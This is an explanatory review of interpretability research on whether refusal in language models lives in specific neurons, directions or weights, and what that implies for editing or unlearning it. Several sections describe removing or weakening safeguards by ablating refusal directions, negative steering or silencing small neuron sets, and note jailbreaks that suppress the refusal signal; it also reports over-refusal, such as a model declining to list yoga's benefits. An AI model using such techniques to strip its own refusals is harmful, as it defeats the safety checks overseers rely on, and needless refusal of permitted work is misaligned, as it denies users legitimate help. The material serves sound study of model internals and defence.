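# Whether refusal is localised in specific weights or neurons of a language model, and what that means for editing or unlearning it

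## What does it mean to say that refusal is localised?

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a user asked, often in a single line beginning "I'm sorry, but I can't". Developers want models to refuse harmful requests. Refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful is called over-refusal. Models also decline questions they don't know the answer to, but *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) notes that developers usually train this behaviour with different data and at a different stage. The dispute over localisation is mostly about refusal on grounds of harm.

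Some researchers trace refusal to a handful of neurons, a few layers or one pattern of internal activity, while others find it spread through the network. If refusal is confined to one small part, an engineer might strengthen or narrow it by changing only that part, and an attacker might remove it just as easily. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "localised" to mean different things and test for it in different ways.

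### How a model comes to refuse

A chat model starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model may refuse some requests, but not reliably. The refusals users see come mostly from post-training, the later stages of training that turn the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests paired with the responses they want, and adjust it to make those responses more probable. If some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that when such pairs make up about 5% of the training examples, that is often enough to produce safe responses to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

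A second stage usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the compared pairs. *RISA* (2026) reviews both methods and the familiar side effect that a model given too much safety training starts to refuse safe prompts.

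A base model and the aligned model made from it normally share an architecture and differ only in the values of their weights, so any account of where refusal is located has to start from those weights and what they do.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change when the input does.

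For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each token separately. If $h$ is the residual stream entering a layer, the layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

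Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's initial encoding plus everything earlier components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, points to this additive structure as the reason researchers can split a model's computation into contributions from separate components.

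A neuron is one unit inside an MLP. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron has one row of $W_1$ and one column of $W_2$. The row determines which patterns in the residual stream switch the neuron on, and the column determines what vector the neuron then adds. Attention also has subunits, called heads, which work in parallel.

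Many neurons respond to several unrelated ideas, so researchers often look for directions instead. A direction is a pattern across all the numbers in the residual stream, and its strength can be measured as a single value. A refusal direction is one whose strength differs between harmful and harmless requests and affects whether the model refuses.

People have four main ways of changing what such a model does.

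In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in the prompt, called shots. The examples change the model's activations but not its weights.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes all of a model's weights or only a chosen subset. The changes persist for every later prompt.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, and also leaves the weights unchanged. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, write it as $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. If $v$ points towards refusal, a positive $\alpha$ makes refusal more likely and a negative $\alpha$ makes it less likely.

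Unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular behaviour or piece of knowledge. It usually uses a retain set, a collection of examples intended to preserve whatever should not change.

### Stored, computed, represented

"Refusal is localised" can be a claim about storage, computation or representation. The storage claim is that a small share of the weights accounts for the difference between a model that refuses and one that does not. The computation claim is that a few components, at a few tokens, carry out the computation that leads the model to refuse a harmful request. The representation claim is that the result of the computation, however the model performs it, lies along one or a few directions in the residual stream. Papers often move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

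A model could represent refusal along a single direction even though the weights that produce it are spread across every layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists the matrices that write to the residual stream: those that encode the input tokens, and the output matrices of attention and the MLP in every layer. Any of these matrices can add a little of the same vector.

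Computation can also be local when storage is not local in any useful sense. Suppose the decision to refuse happens in only one MLP, in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers and whose MLPs have four times as many neurons. That MLP holds two matrices of about 67 million weights each, and the decision may depend on most of those roughly 134 million weights. The decision also need not depend on a single direction, since the same MLP could respond to one pattern for requests about weapons and a quite different one for requests about fraud.

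Conversely, an aligned model could differ from its base model in very few weights and still compute refusals across most of the network. A base model can already write refusals because its training text contains many of them. Safety training could therefore alter only a few weights in an early layer, just enough for harmful requests to produce a signal that later layers turn into "I'm sorry". A researcher who switched off components one at a time would still find many that mattered.

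Every answer a model gives depends on a great many weights, so saying that refusal is "stored in" particular weights is meaningful only relative to a comparison. The natural comparison is between an aligned model and its base model. It identifies the weights that training changed in ways that help produce refusal, but not all the weights the model uses when it refuses.

### Four tests

Each of these claims becomes testable once a researcher names a part of the model and says what should happen when that part changes.

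The oldest test is for necessity. Researchers remove a part of the model and see whether refusal stops. The usual method is ablation, which replaces a component's activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of the behaviour after ablation to the behaviour before. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests when intact and 30% with the part removed, the score is $1 - 0.3/0.9$, or about 0.67.

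To test sufficiency, researchers add the part and see whether the model refuses. Barez and colleagues use a demanding version, in which the part keeps its normal activations and everything outside it is set to reference values. Many studies use a milder version, adding the part to a run in which the model would not otherwise have refused.

Activation patching can test for either sufficiency or necessity. The researcher picks two prompts that are as similar as possible, except that the model refuses one and answers the other. They run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on the other, replacing a chosen activation with the saved one. If an activation from the refused prompt makes the model refuse the other prompt, it was sufficient to produce refusal there. If an activation from the answered prompt stops a refusal, the activation it replaced was necessary for that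 refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that neither result implies the other. They add that patching can only detect components that handle the difference between the two prompts. If both are polite questions in English, it won't detect components that track politeness or English.

Patching works on activations. To test where refusal is stored in the weights, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) use a weight transplant in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They copy chosen weights from an aligned model into a base model of the same architecture and count the refusals that result.

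| Method | What the researcher changes | Test it performs | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's activations, set to zero or an average | Necessity | Computation |
| Patching from a refusing run into an answering run | One activation, copied across | Sufficiency | Computation |
| Patching from an answering run into a refusing run | One activation, copied across | Necessity | Computation |
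| Transplant from an aligned model into its base | Selected weights | Sufficiency | Storage |
| Steering towards refusal | The residual stream, by adding a vector | Sufficiency | Representation |

The table sorts methods by their ordinary use. Ablating a direction rather than a component tests whether a representation is necessary for refusal, and copying a base model's weights into an aligned model would test whether the stored weights are necessary.

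No single method in the table covers specificity, meaning how much else an intervention changes. Scrambling an entire layer, for example, may well end refusal because the model can no longer write sentences. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an intervention moves refusal by 60 points and two control tasks by 20 points each, specificity is 0.6. The figure depends heavily on which controls the researcher chooses.

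Studies most easily skip the last test, uniqueness, which is whether another part of the same size would have done as well. The common control is a random set. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study that includes refusal, compares its selected set of connections with three random sets of the same size. This is a real check, but Wang and Veitch (2025) give a reason to want a stronger one in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness rather than refusal, and compared 16 attention heads that looked important with random sets of 16 from the model's 1,024. The chosen heads did clearly better under a standard edit, but when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. A fair test of uniqueness therefore has to use the best edit for each location it compares.

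Passing one test of localisation is little evidence of passing the others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show how easily claims can go beyond the evidence. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal, but it may not compute refusal, and later layers may not use the information. If changing the activations changes refusal, the researcher has found a way to control refusal on the prompts tested, but needs further evidence to call it the refusal mechanism. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

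An intervention can even change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case, not about refusal, in which patching along a direction changed the model's answer by carrying a signal into a normally dormant pathway. The successful patch seemed to support an explanation that was wrong.

### Two neurons and a threshold

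A toy example shows why a component can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient, and vice versa. Suppose a model adds up a refusal score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. On a harmful request, two neurons each add 3 and nothing else contributes, so the score is 6.

If the threshold is 2, removing either neuron lowers the score to 3, which is still high enough for the model to refuse, so neither neuron is necessary. When both neurons are off, turning on either one raises the score from 0 to 3 and the model refuses, so each is sufficient.

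If the threshold is instead 5 and the neurons are unchanged, removing either neuron leaves a score of 3, which is below the threshold, so the model answers. Each neuron is therefore necessary for refusal, but neither is sufficient on its own.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two situations as logic gates. With the low threshold, the neurons form an OR gate, and only removing components one at a time will find neither of them. The high threshold makes them an AND gate, and both will be missed if components are only added one at a time. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) repeats the analysis and proposes running both kinds of experiment. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, similarly recommends counting a component as a cause if silencing it weakens the behaviour or forcing it on produces the behaviour.

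Removing both neurons at once would also expose the OR gate, but the experimenter has to know which two to try. A layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 50 million pairs, and the redundant group may contain more than two neurons.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown this exact kind of redundancy in a large language model, and thought that overlapping causes usually add up, each making a measurable difference. The toy model also behaves this way. With the threshold at 2, removing one neuron cuts the score from 6 to 3 but leaves the refusal intact. Counting only refusals would therefore miss the neuron's effect, which shows up in the underlying score.

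Backup components are better documented and are a bigger problem for ablation. They have little effect until another component is disabled, then partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. In a version of the toy model with a backup, one neuron adds 3 to the score, and the second adds 2.1 only when the first is off. With the threshold at 2, removing either neuron alone changes no refusals, and removing the second doesn't even change the score. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing the main component first, then looking for components whose removal matters more than it did before.

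Whether the neurons are necessary also depends on the threshold, which the rest of the model sets. Raising it from 2 to 5 makes the same two neurons, with the same weights, go from dispensable to indispensable. Similarly, transplanted weights that produce refusal in one base model may fail in another whose other weights set a higher threshold. A result about necessity or sufficiency therefore describes a part within a particular model, under the particular intervention tested.

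### Counting refusals

All four tests require a way to tell whether the model refused. The quickest is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues compile a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and count any response that contains one as a refusal. This method is repeatable and catches the stock refusals that models learn in training, but it cannot show whether the rest of the response is coherent or harmful.

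A faster variant uses only the first token. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of openers such as "I'm" and "Sorry" with that of openers such as "Sure" and "Here", which gives the kind of graded score the toy model needed. In the saved outputs of one model, all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". The shortcut depends on how a given model phrases its responses, so the study also checks it against a judge that reads the full text.

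Such a judge is usually another language model. Arditi and colleagues use one alongside their phrase list to label each response safe or unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues use a model to judge harmful answers and phrase matching to detect over-refusal. Zong and colleagues read every answer themselves and count one as a refusal only if it explicitly rejects the request because of the harm in it. They separately note answers that contain no useful harmful information but don't explicitly refuse.

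A lower refusal rate need not mean more harm, partly because a model that has stopped saying "I'm sorry" may produce nonsense or a vague, useless reply. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that an intervention cut the refusal rate in four Llama models by between 37 and 68 percentage points, while a judge's score for harmful compliance rose by only 6% on average. In Qwen models the same judge's score rose by 31%. The two families would have looked much more alike if only the refusal rate had been measured.

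A phrase list can also overcount refusals. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied models that should decline when an image does not support an answer, and found that refusal rates near the maximum concealed mixed responses, which both decline and answer. A phrase list would count each of those as a refusal.

Some developers now lower refusal rates on purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) replaces a reward for refusing correctly with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little, so the model does best by giving whatever help stays within the rules. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, a model trained this way gave safer responses to requests that could serve good or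 bad ends, and about equally safe responses to openly malicious ones.

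## Is refusal a single direction in a model's activations?

The idea that refusal comes down to one direction dates from 2024, when Arditi and colleagues put it in the title of their paper. They wanted a vector in the residual stream that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers, and they used a simple method, difference in means. They ran each model on harmful requests and averaged its activations at one layer and one token, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the second average from the first:

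$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(p)$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and token $i$ when the model processes prompt $p$, and each $D$ is a set of prompts. If the stream held only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged $(5, 2)$ while harmless ones averaged $(1, 2)$, the difference would be $(4, 0)$, which means the two groups would differ on average only in the first number.

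Each set held 128 requests. A chat prompt ends with a few template tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues measured activations at these tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. Each combination of layer and template token gives a candidate vector. They kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests while changing little else.

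They repeated this for 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models' refusal of harmful requests also depended on the vector's direction.

The direction passed tests of sufficiency and necessity, but the experiment did not test whether it was the only one that would. Arditi and colleagues picked the best of many candidates, and they describe the paper as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find such directions. The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and they leave open what it represents, which might be something like "harm" or "danger".

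Difference in means also picks up anything else that differs on average between the two sets, including topic and vocabulary. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites an argument that a difference measured at the user's own words can simply reflect word choice. A vector that reflected only word choice would be unlikely to make a model refuse to discuss yoga, so this one must carry something more, but it could still mix refusal with other differences between the sets.

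### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions by training instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it affected refusals without changing answers to harmless requests. The search can be repeated with extra conditions, such as requiring the next vector to be at right angles to the last.

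They found whole regions of directions that work. Each region is a cone, the set of all mixtures of a few perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in non-negative amounts:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \text{ leaving out the zero vector.}$$

With two such vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The amount of each vector cannot be negative, because a negative amount would make the model less likely to refuse.

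Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring the effect of each direction. More of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions rose, and in small models this happened at fewer dimensions. This may be because small models have a narrower residual stream, which holds 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

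A cone of refusal directions might still reflect a single mechanism, even if the directions are perpendicular. Removing a vector $v$ from an activation leaves its strength along a perpendicular vector $r$ unchanged at that point, but later layers then compute on an altered input, so the strength along $r$ can change there. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

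They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Write $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ for the activation at layer $l$ when $v$ has been removed throughout the model. Two directions are independent if, at every layer,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v).$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training towards this standard produced several more directions that barely affected one another. Each influenced refusal more than a random vector did, though the later ones were weaker. In the smallest Gemma model, acting on several directions together had a larger effect than acting on one, as expected if each contributes separately.

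I would be a mistake to read the number of directions as a count of mechanisms.

 

Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction towards the same target responses, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. They note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A trained direction might also work through a pathway the model rarely uses, though they partly addressed this concern by showing that changing a prompt's text could shift activations along one of the new directions.

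What Arditi and colleagues saw is compatible with refusal involving several directions. If each direction adds to a refusal score, like the neurons in the toy model with the higher threshold, refusal could depend on every one of them. Adding more than the usual amount of any one could still trigger refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request it represents as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mismatches to separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply.

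The researchers first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests the model refused and one for harmless requests it accepted, at both the end of the instruction and the end of the template. They then compared these clusters with the activations for harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the instruction, these activations lay nearer the cluster that matched the request's harmfulness, but at the end of the template they lay nearer the one that matched whether the model refused.

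Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. Steering along either made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two directions by refusal rates alone. They therefore also asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". The normal answer for a harmless request is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

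The second half of that result is weaker than the first. In response to the team's post on the forum LessWrong, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a model answering "No" has not declined to answer. The reply was that the direction mostly encourages words associated with refusal, and that "No" is one of them here. But if the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No", that answer is poor evidence that the model's assessment of the request stayed the same. The switch to "Certainly" is harder to explain this way, because a vector that only encouraged refusal words should not produce it.

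The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. That would fit with many kinds of harm feeding into one common response. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. Further training models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

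If the signal survives when refusal fails, it might serve as an alarm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested it on harmful prompts that used persuasion. With the Qwen2 model, it classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* finds that, across 15 models, internal monitors have no advantage over treating the model's own refusal as the alarm when both have the same false alarm rate. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions.

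### Different refusals, one control

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question lacks essential details or asks for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories. Six concerned safety, content policy or professional advice, two concerned the model's limits, two concerned unclear or incomplete requests, and one consisted of harmless requests that look harmful.

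In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), though several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety categories grouped together, separate from most of the others.

Steering made these differences almost disappear. Joad and colleagues assembled 200 prompts on which the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. When steered strongly along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful requests and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Accuracy stayed near 50% because steering added about as many wrong refusals as correct ones. Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model behaved similarly, with a few exceptions. For example, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed how often Qwen refused at the strength reported.

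Some of this convergence is unavoidable, since any two vectors will seem to have the same effect once the model refuses nearly everything. But Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests still rose together.

The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals about not being human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Some safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

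Joad and colleagues then broke the directions down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while a larger number of less common features were tied to particular subjects or styles. This suggests that the 11 directions are different mixtures of partly shared features.

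The directions are nearly interchangeable for steering a model towards refusal, but refusals do not all depend on the same one. When the researchers removed the safety direction, many refusals based on inability or missing information remained.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, suggest that different refusal vectors can have similar effects because they act through mostly the same connections in the model. They obtained refusal vectors by three methods, and the vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which connections between later components carried each vector's effect. The sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector accounted for most of the effect of another. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

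Most of the steering vectors' effect passed through the content that attention heads move between tokens. Which tokens the heads attended to mattered much less, since fixing the attention patterns at their unsteered values reduced the effect by only 8.83%. Different vectors can produce the same refusal because later layers process them through the same pathways.

### Not knowing and not being willing

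Joad and colleagues took their categories from different benchmarks, so the directions for those categories may differ partly because the topics do. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reduces that problem with 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set has a question the model should decline for lack of knowledge, a similar one it should decline on safety grounds, and a lightly edited, answerable version of each. For instance, one prompt might ask for an invented person's contact details and another for those of a real private individual.

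The study subtracts the activations for each answerable version from those for its refused counterpart and averages the differences, giving one direction for each type of refusal. It covers three chat models and three variants with extra training in both types. At the layer where the two directions agreed most closely, their cosine ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Choosing this layer inflates the figure, but the overlap is still well above the typical value across Joad and colleagues' categories. Matched wording probably explains part of that difference.

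The study also splits each direction into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add little information beyond the cosine, since they follow from it by trigonometry. Simple classifiers provide independent support, as they distinguished refused from answered prompts far better using the shared part than using the remainder.

A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from activations was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about as accurate as on safety refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The safety direction seems to contain more of what the two types of refusal share, while the knowledge direction contains more that is specific to not knowing.

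Signals specific to the knowledge type stayed near zero through most of the network and separated sharply from the safety type in the last layers. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two types contrasted words about availability with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The study describes this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that steering directions differ mostly in how the model refuses. However, the layer-by-layer pattern is a correlation and does not prove that the model makes two successive decisions.

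### Across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. They found that a direction computed in English controlled refusal in nearly all of them, which suggests that it does not just reflect English phrases. Directions computed in German, Chinese and Thai also transferred between languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages.

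Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, the three main models complied with between 57% and 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with less than 10% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced its compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%.

The refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel. But Wang and colleagues computed each direction only from harmful prompts that the model already tended to refuse, which makes agreement between languages more likely. Their results show that refusals look alike across languages when they occur, but are weaker evidence of how reliably a harmful request triggers one.

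Wang and colleagues argue that harmful requests in languages other than English can fail to trigger refusal because the model's activations don't separate them enough from harmless ones. They scored how cleanly the two groups separated and found the clearest separation in English in all three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. However, the score predicts refusal imperfectly. Yoruba scored 0.32 in the same model, but the model refused far less often in Yoruba than in German.

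### One direction, thousands of numbers

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) appear to contradict the idea that refusal is a single direction in *Refusal Steering*, a study of political topics. They found that the ten largest entries of a refusal vector in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model held only 1.9% of the vector's total magnitude. They concluded that refusal information is spread across many dimensions rather than concentrated in a single direction.

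Here "dimension" means one of the numbers that make up the residual stream, and a single direction can use all of them. In a two-number stream, the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ uses both numbers, yet all its multiples lie on one line, and a single value gives an activation's position along that line. The same is true with 4,096 numbers. If a vector's entries were all equal, its top ten would hold about 0.24% of the magnitude, and it would still define one line. The result shows that the refusal vector is dense, which is compatible with a single direction controlling refusal.

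Dense vectors can also contain entries that hardly matter. Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of the entries in their steering vectors to zero and kept most of the effect. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, that would leave about 160 to 610 entries in use, so the effect would still depend on many entries.

García-Ferrero and colleagues also used steering to cut the 80-billion-parameter model's refusals on sensitive Chinese political topics from 92% to 24%, while it still refused 99% of harmful requests in a standard test. So the two kinds of refusal could be separated in that model. In two models with 4 billion parameters, refusal of harmful requests fell along with political refusal. They suggest that the two kinds are further apart in larger models, which would fit Wollschläger and colleagues' finding of larger cones in larger models. But even in the large model, the separation depended on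 the method for computing the steering vector and on the prompts used.

### Where the direction comes from

A direction describes activations, and many parts of a model can contribute to it. In the notation of *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), where $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$, the total along a refusal direction $\hat r$ of length 1 after all $L$ layers is

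$$\hat r \cdot x^{(L)} = \hat r \cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\hat r \cdot a^{(l)} + \hat r \cdot m^{(l)}\right).$$

A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP outputs, each of which can raise or lower the total. The equation does not determine how evenly their contributions are spread, so researchers have to measure it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that the effect on refusal is spread across many attention heads. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' combined effect and the top ten for 45%, while reaching 80% took 67 heads. One of the top ten pushed against refusal. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model wrote along the refusal direction at the token where the decision formed.

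*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that MLPs raised the score of refusal words relative to compliance words more than attention did in 11 of 12 configurations. The two studies use different measures, so their findings about which component matters more may not conflict. In both, the refusal signal builds up over several layers.

Many later components also respond to the direction. Cheng and colleagues needed about 900 of 8,790 connections to recover 85% of the steering effect in a small Gemma model, and about 16,100 of 195,865 in a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. These are a minority of the connections, but each one joins whole components that may contain millions of weights. The experiment also measured how the models respond to a vector that researchers inject, which may differ from how they normally arrive at a refusal.

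The refusal direction alone cannot identify the weights that produce it. Suppose one model has a single MLP that adds 6.4 units along $\hat r$ whenever a request is harmful, while an otherwise identical model has 64 components that each add 0.1. Difference in means at the final layer returns the same vector for both. An engineer could remove the signal from the first model by changing that one MLP, but changing one component of the second would remove less than 2% of it.

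## Do a few neurons control refusal?

A small group of neurons could produce a refusal direction, because each neuron adds a whole vector to the residual stream. Several studies report finding such a group. Their estimates of its size range from about 0.01% to about 5% of a model's MLP neurons, partly because the studies use different criteria for control.

### The case for a few neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) defined "safety neurons" as those whose activations change most during safety training. They compared versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma from before and after that training, then copied the safety neurons' activations from the later version into the earlier one as it wrote answers. About 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, were enough to recover more than 90% of the later version's safety performance. Random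 sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced nearly the same safety neurons.

This is only indirect evidence about refusal, because Chen and colleagues measured safety with a reward model's score and did not count refusals. Their training method also only rescaled activations inside the MLPs, so any changes it made had to appear in MLP neurons. They acknowledge that developers often train all of a model's weights and that they don't know how this would affect the result.

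*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* uses contrastive neuron attribution, which applies difference in means to single neurons. The method keeps the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose average activations on harmful and benign prompts differ most. A filter discards neurons that are highly active on almost any prompt. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 0.1% is about 460.

The study silenced these neurons in eight Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models refused 78% to 93% of 100 harmful prompts before the change and 2% to 58% after it. The refusal rate fell by more than half in six of the eight models, and in Qwen 2.5 7B it fell from 87% to 2%. Scores on a broad test of knowledge stayed within a point of normal on average, so general damage to the models probably doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

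Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, report a much smaller group of 50 neurons, or 0.014% of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3 4B. They measured refusal by how much higher the model scored refusing openers than compliant ones. They then looked for neurons that strongly influenced this margin and also responded when a small change to the prompt disrupted refusal.

Silencing the 50 neurons cut the margin by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Silencing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the margin by 0.2%. Liu and colleagues also copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless prompts, and the model refused all six. So in Qwen3 4B the neurons pass tests of necessity and sufficiency, at least when refusal is measured by how the reply begins.

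### Refusing in other words

When Liu and colleagues read whole replies, however, they found that silencing the 50 neurons rarely made the model comply. They gave Qwen3 4B 520 harmful requests with those neurons silenced, and the form of the response changed for about 80% of them. In 296 cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, often going on to describe the legal consequences. Another 96 replies became hedged or unclear. Only three complied, and all three included disclaimers.

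A model that answers a harmful request with only a warning has still declined it. The 50 neurons therefore control the stock wording Qwen3 4B uses to refuse, but have little control over whether it helps.

A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict this. With the same 50 neurons silenced, the model was recorded as complying with 12 of 14 prompts that it had refused when intact. But this test generated only 60 tokens per reply and had no separate category for warnings, so it may have counted many warnings as compliance, which makes the larger test a better guide.

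The warnings continued even after Liu and colleagues silenced 500 neurons. They suggest that the model learned to warn about harm in pretraining, and that safety training only added some stock phrases, which are easier to remove. They also suggest that attention and the residual stream carry the underlying tendency to warn, but their evidence for this is indirect, because they showed only that silencing MLP neurons didn't remove it.

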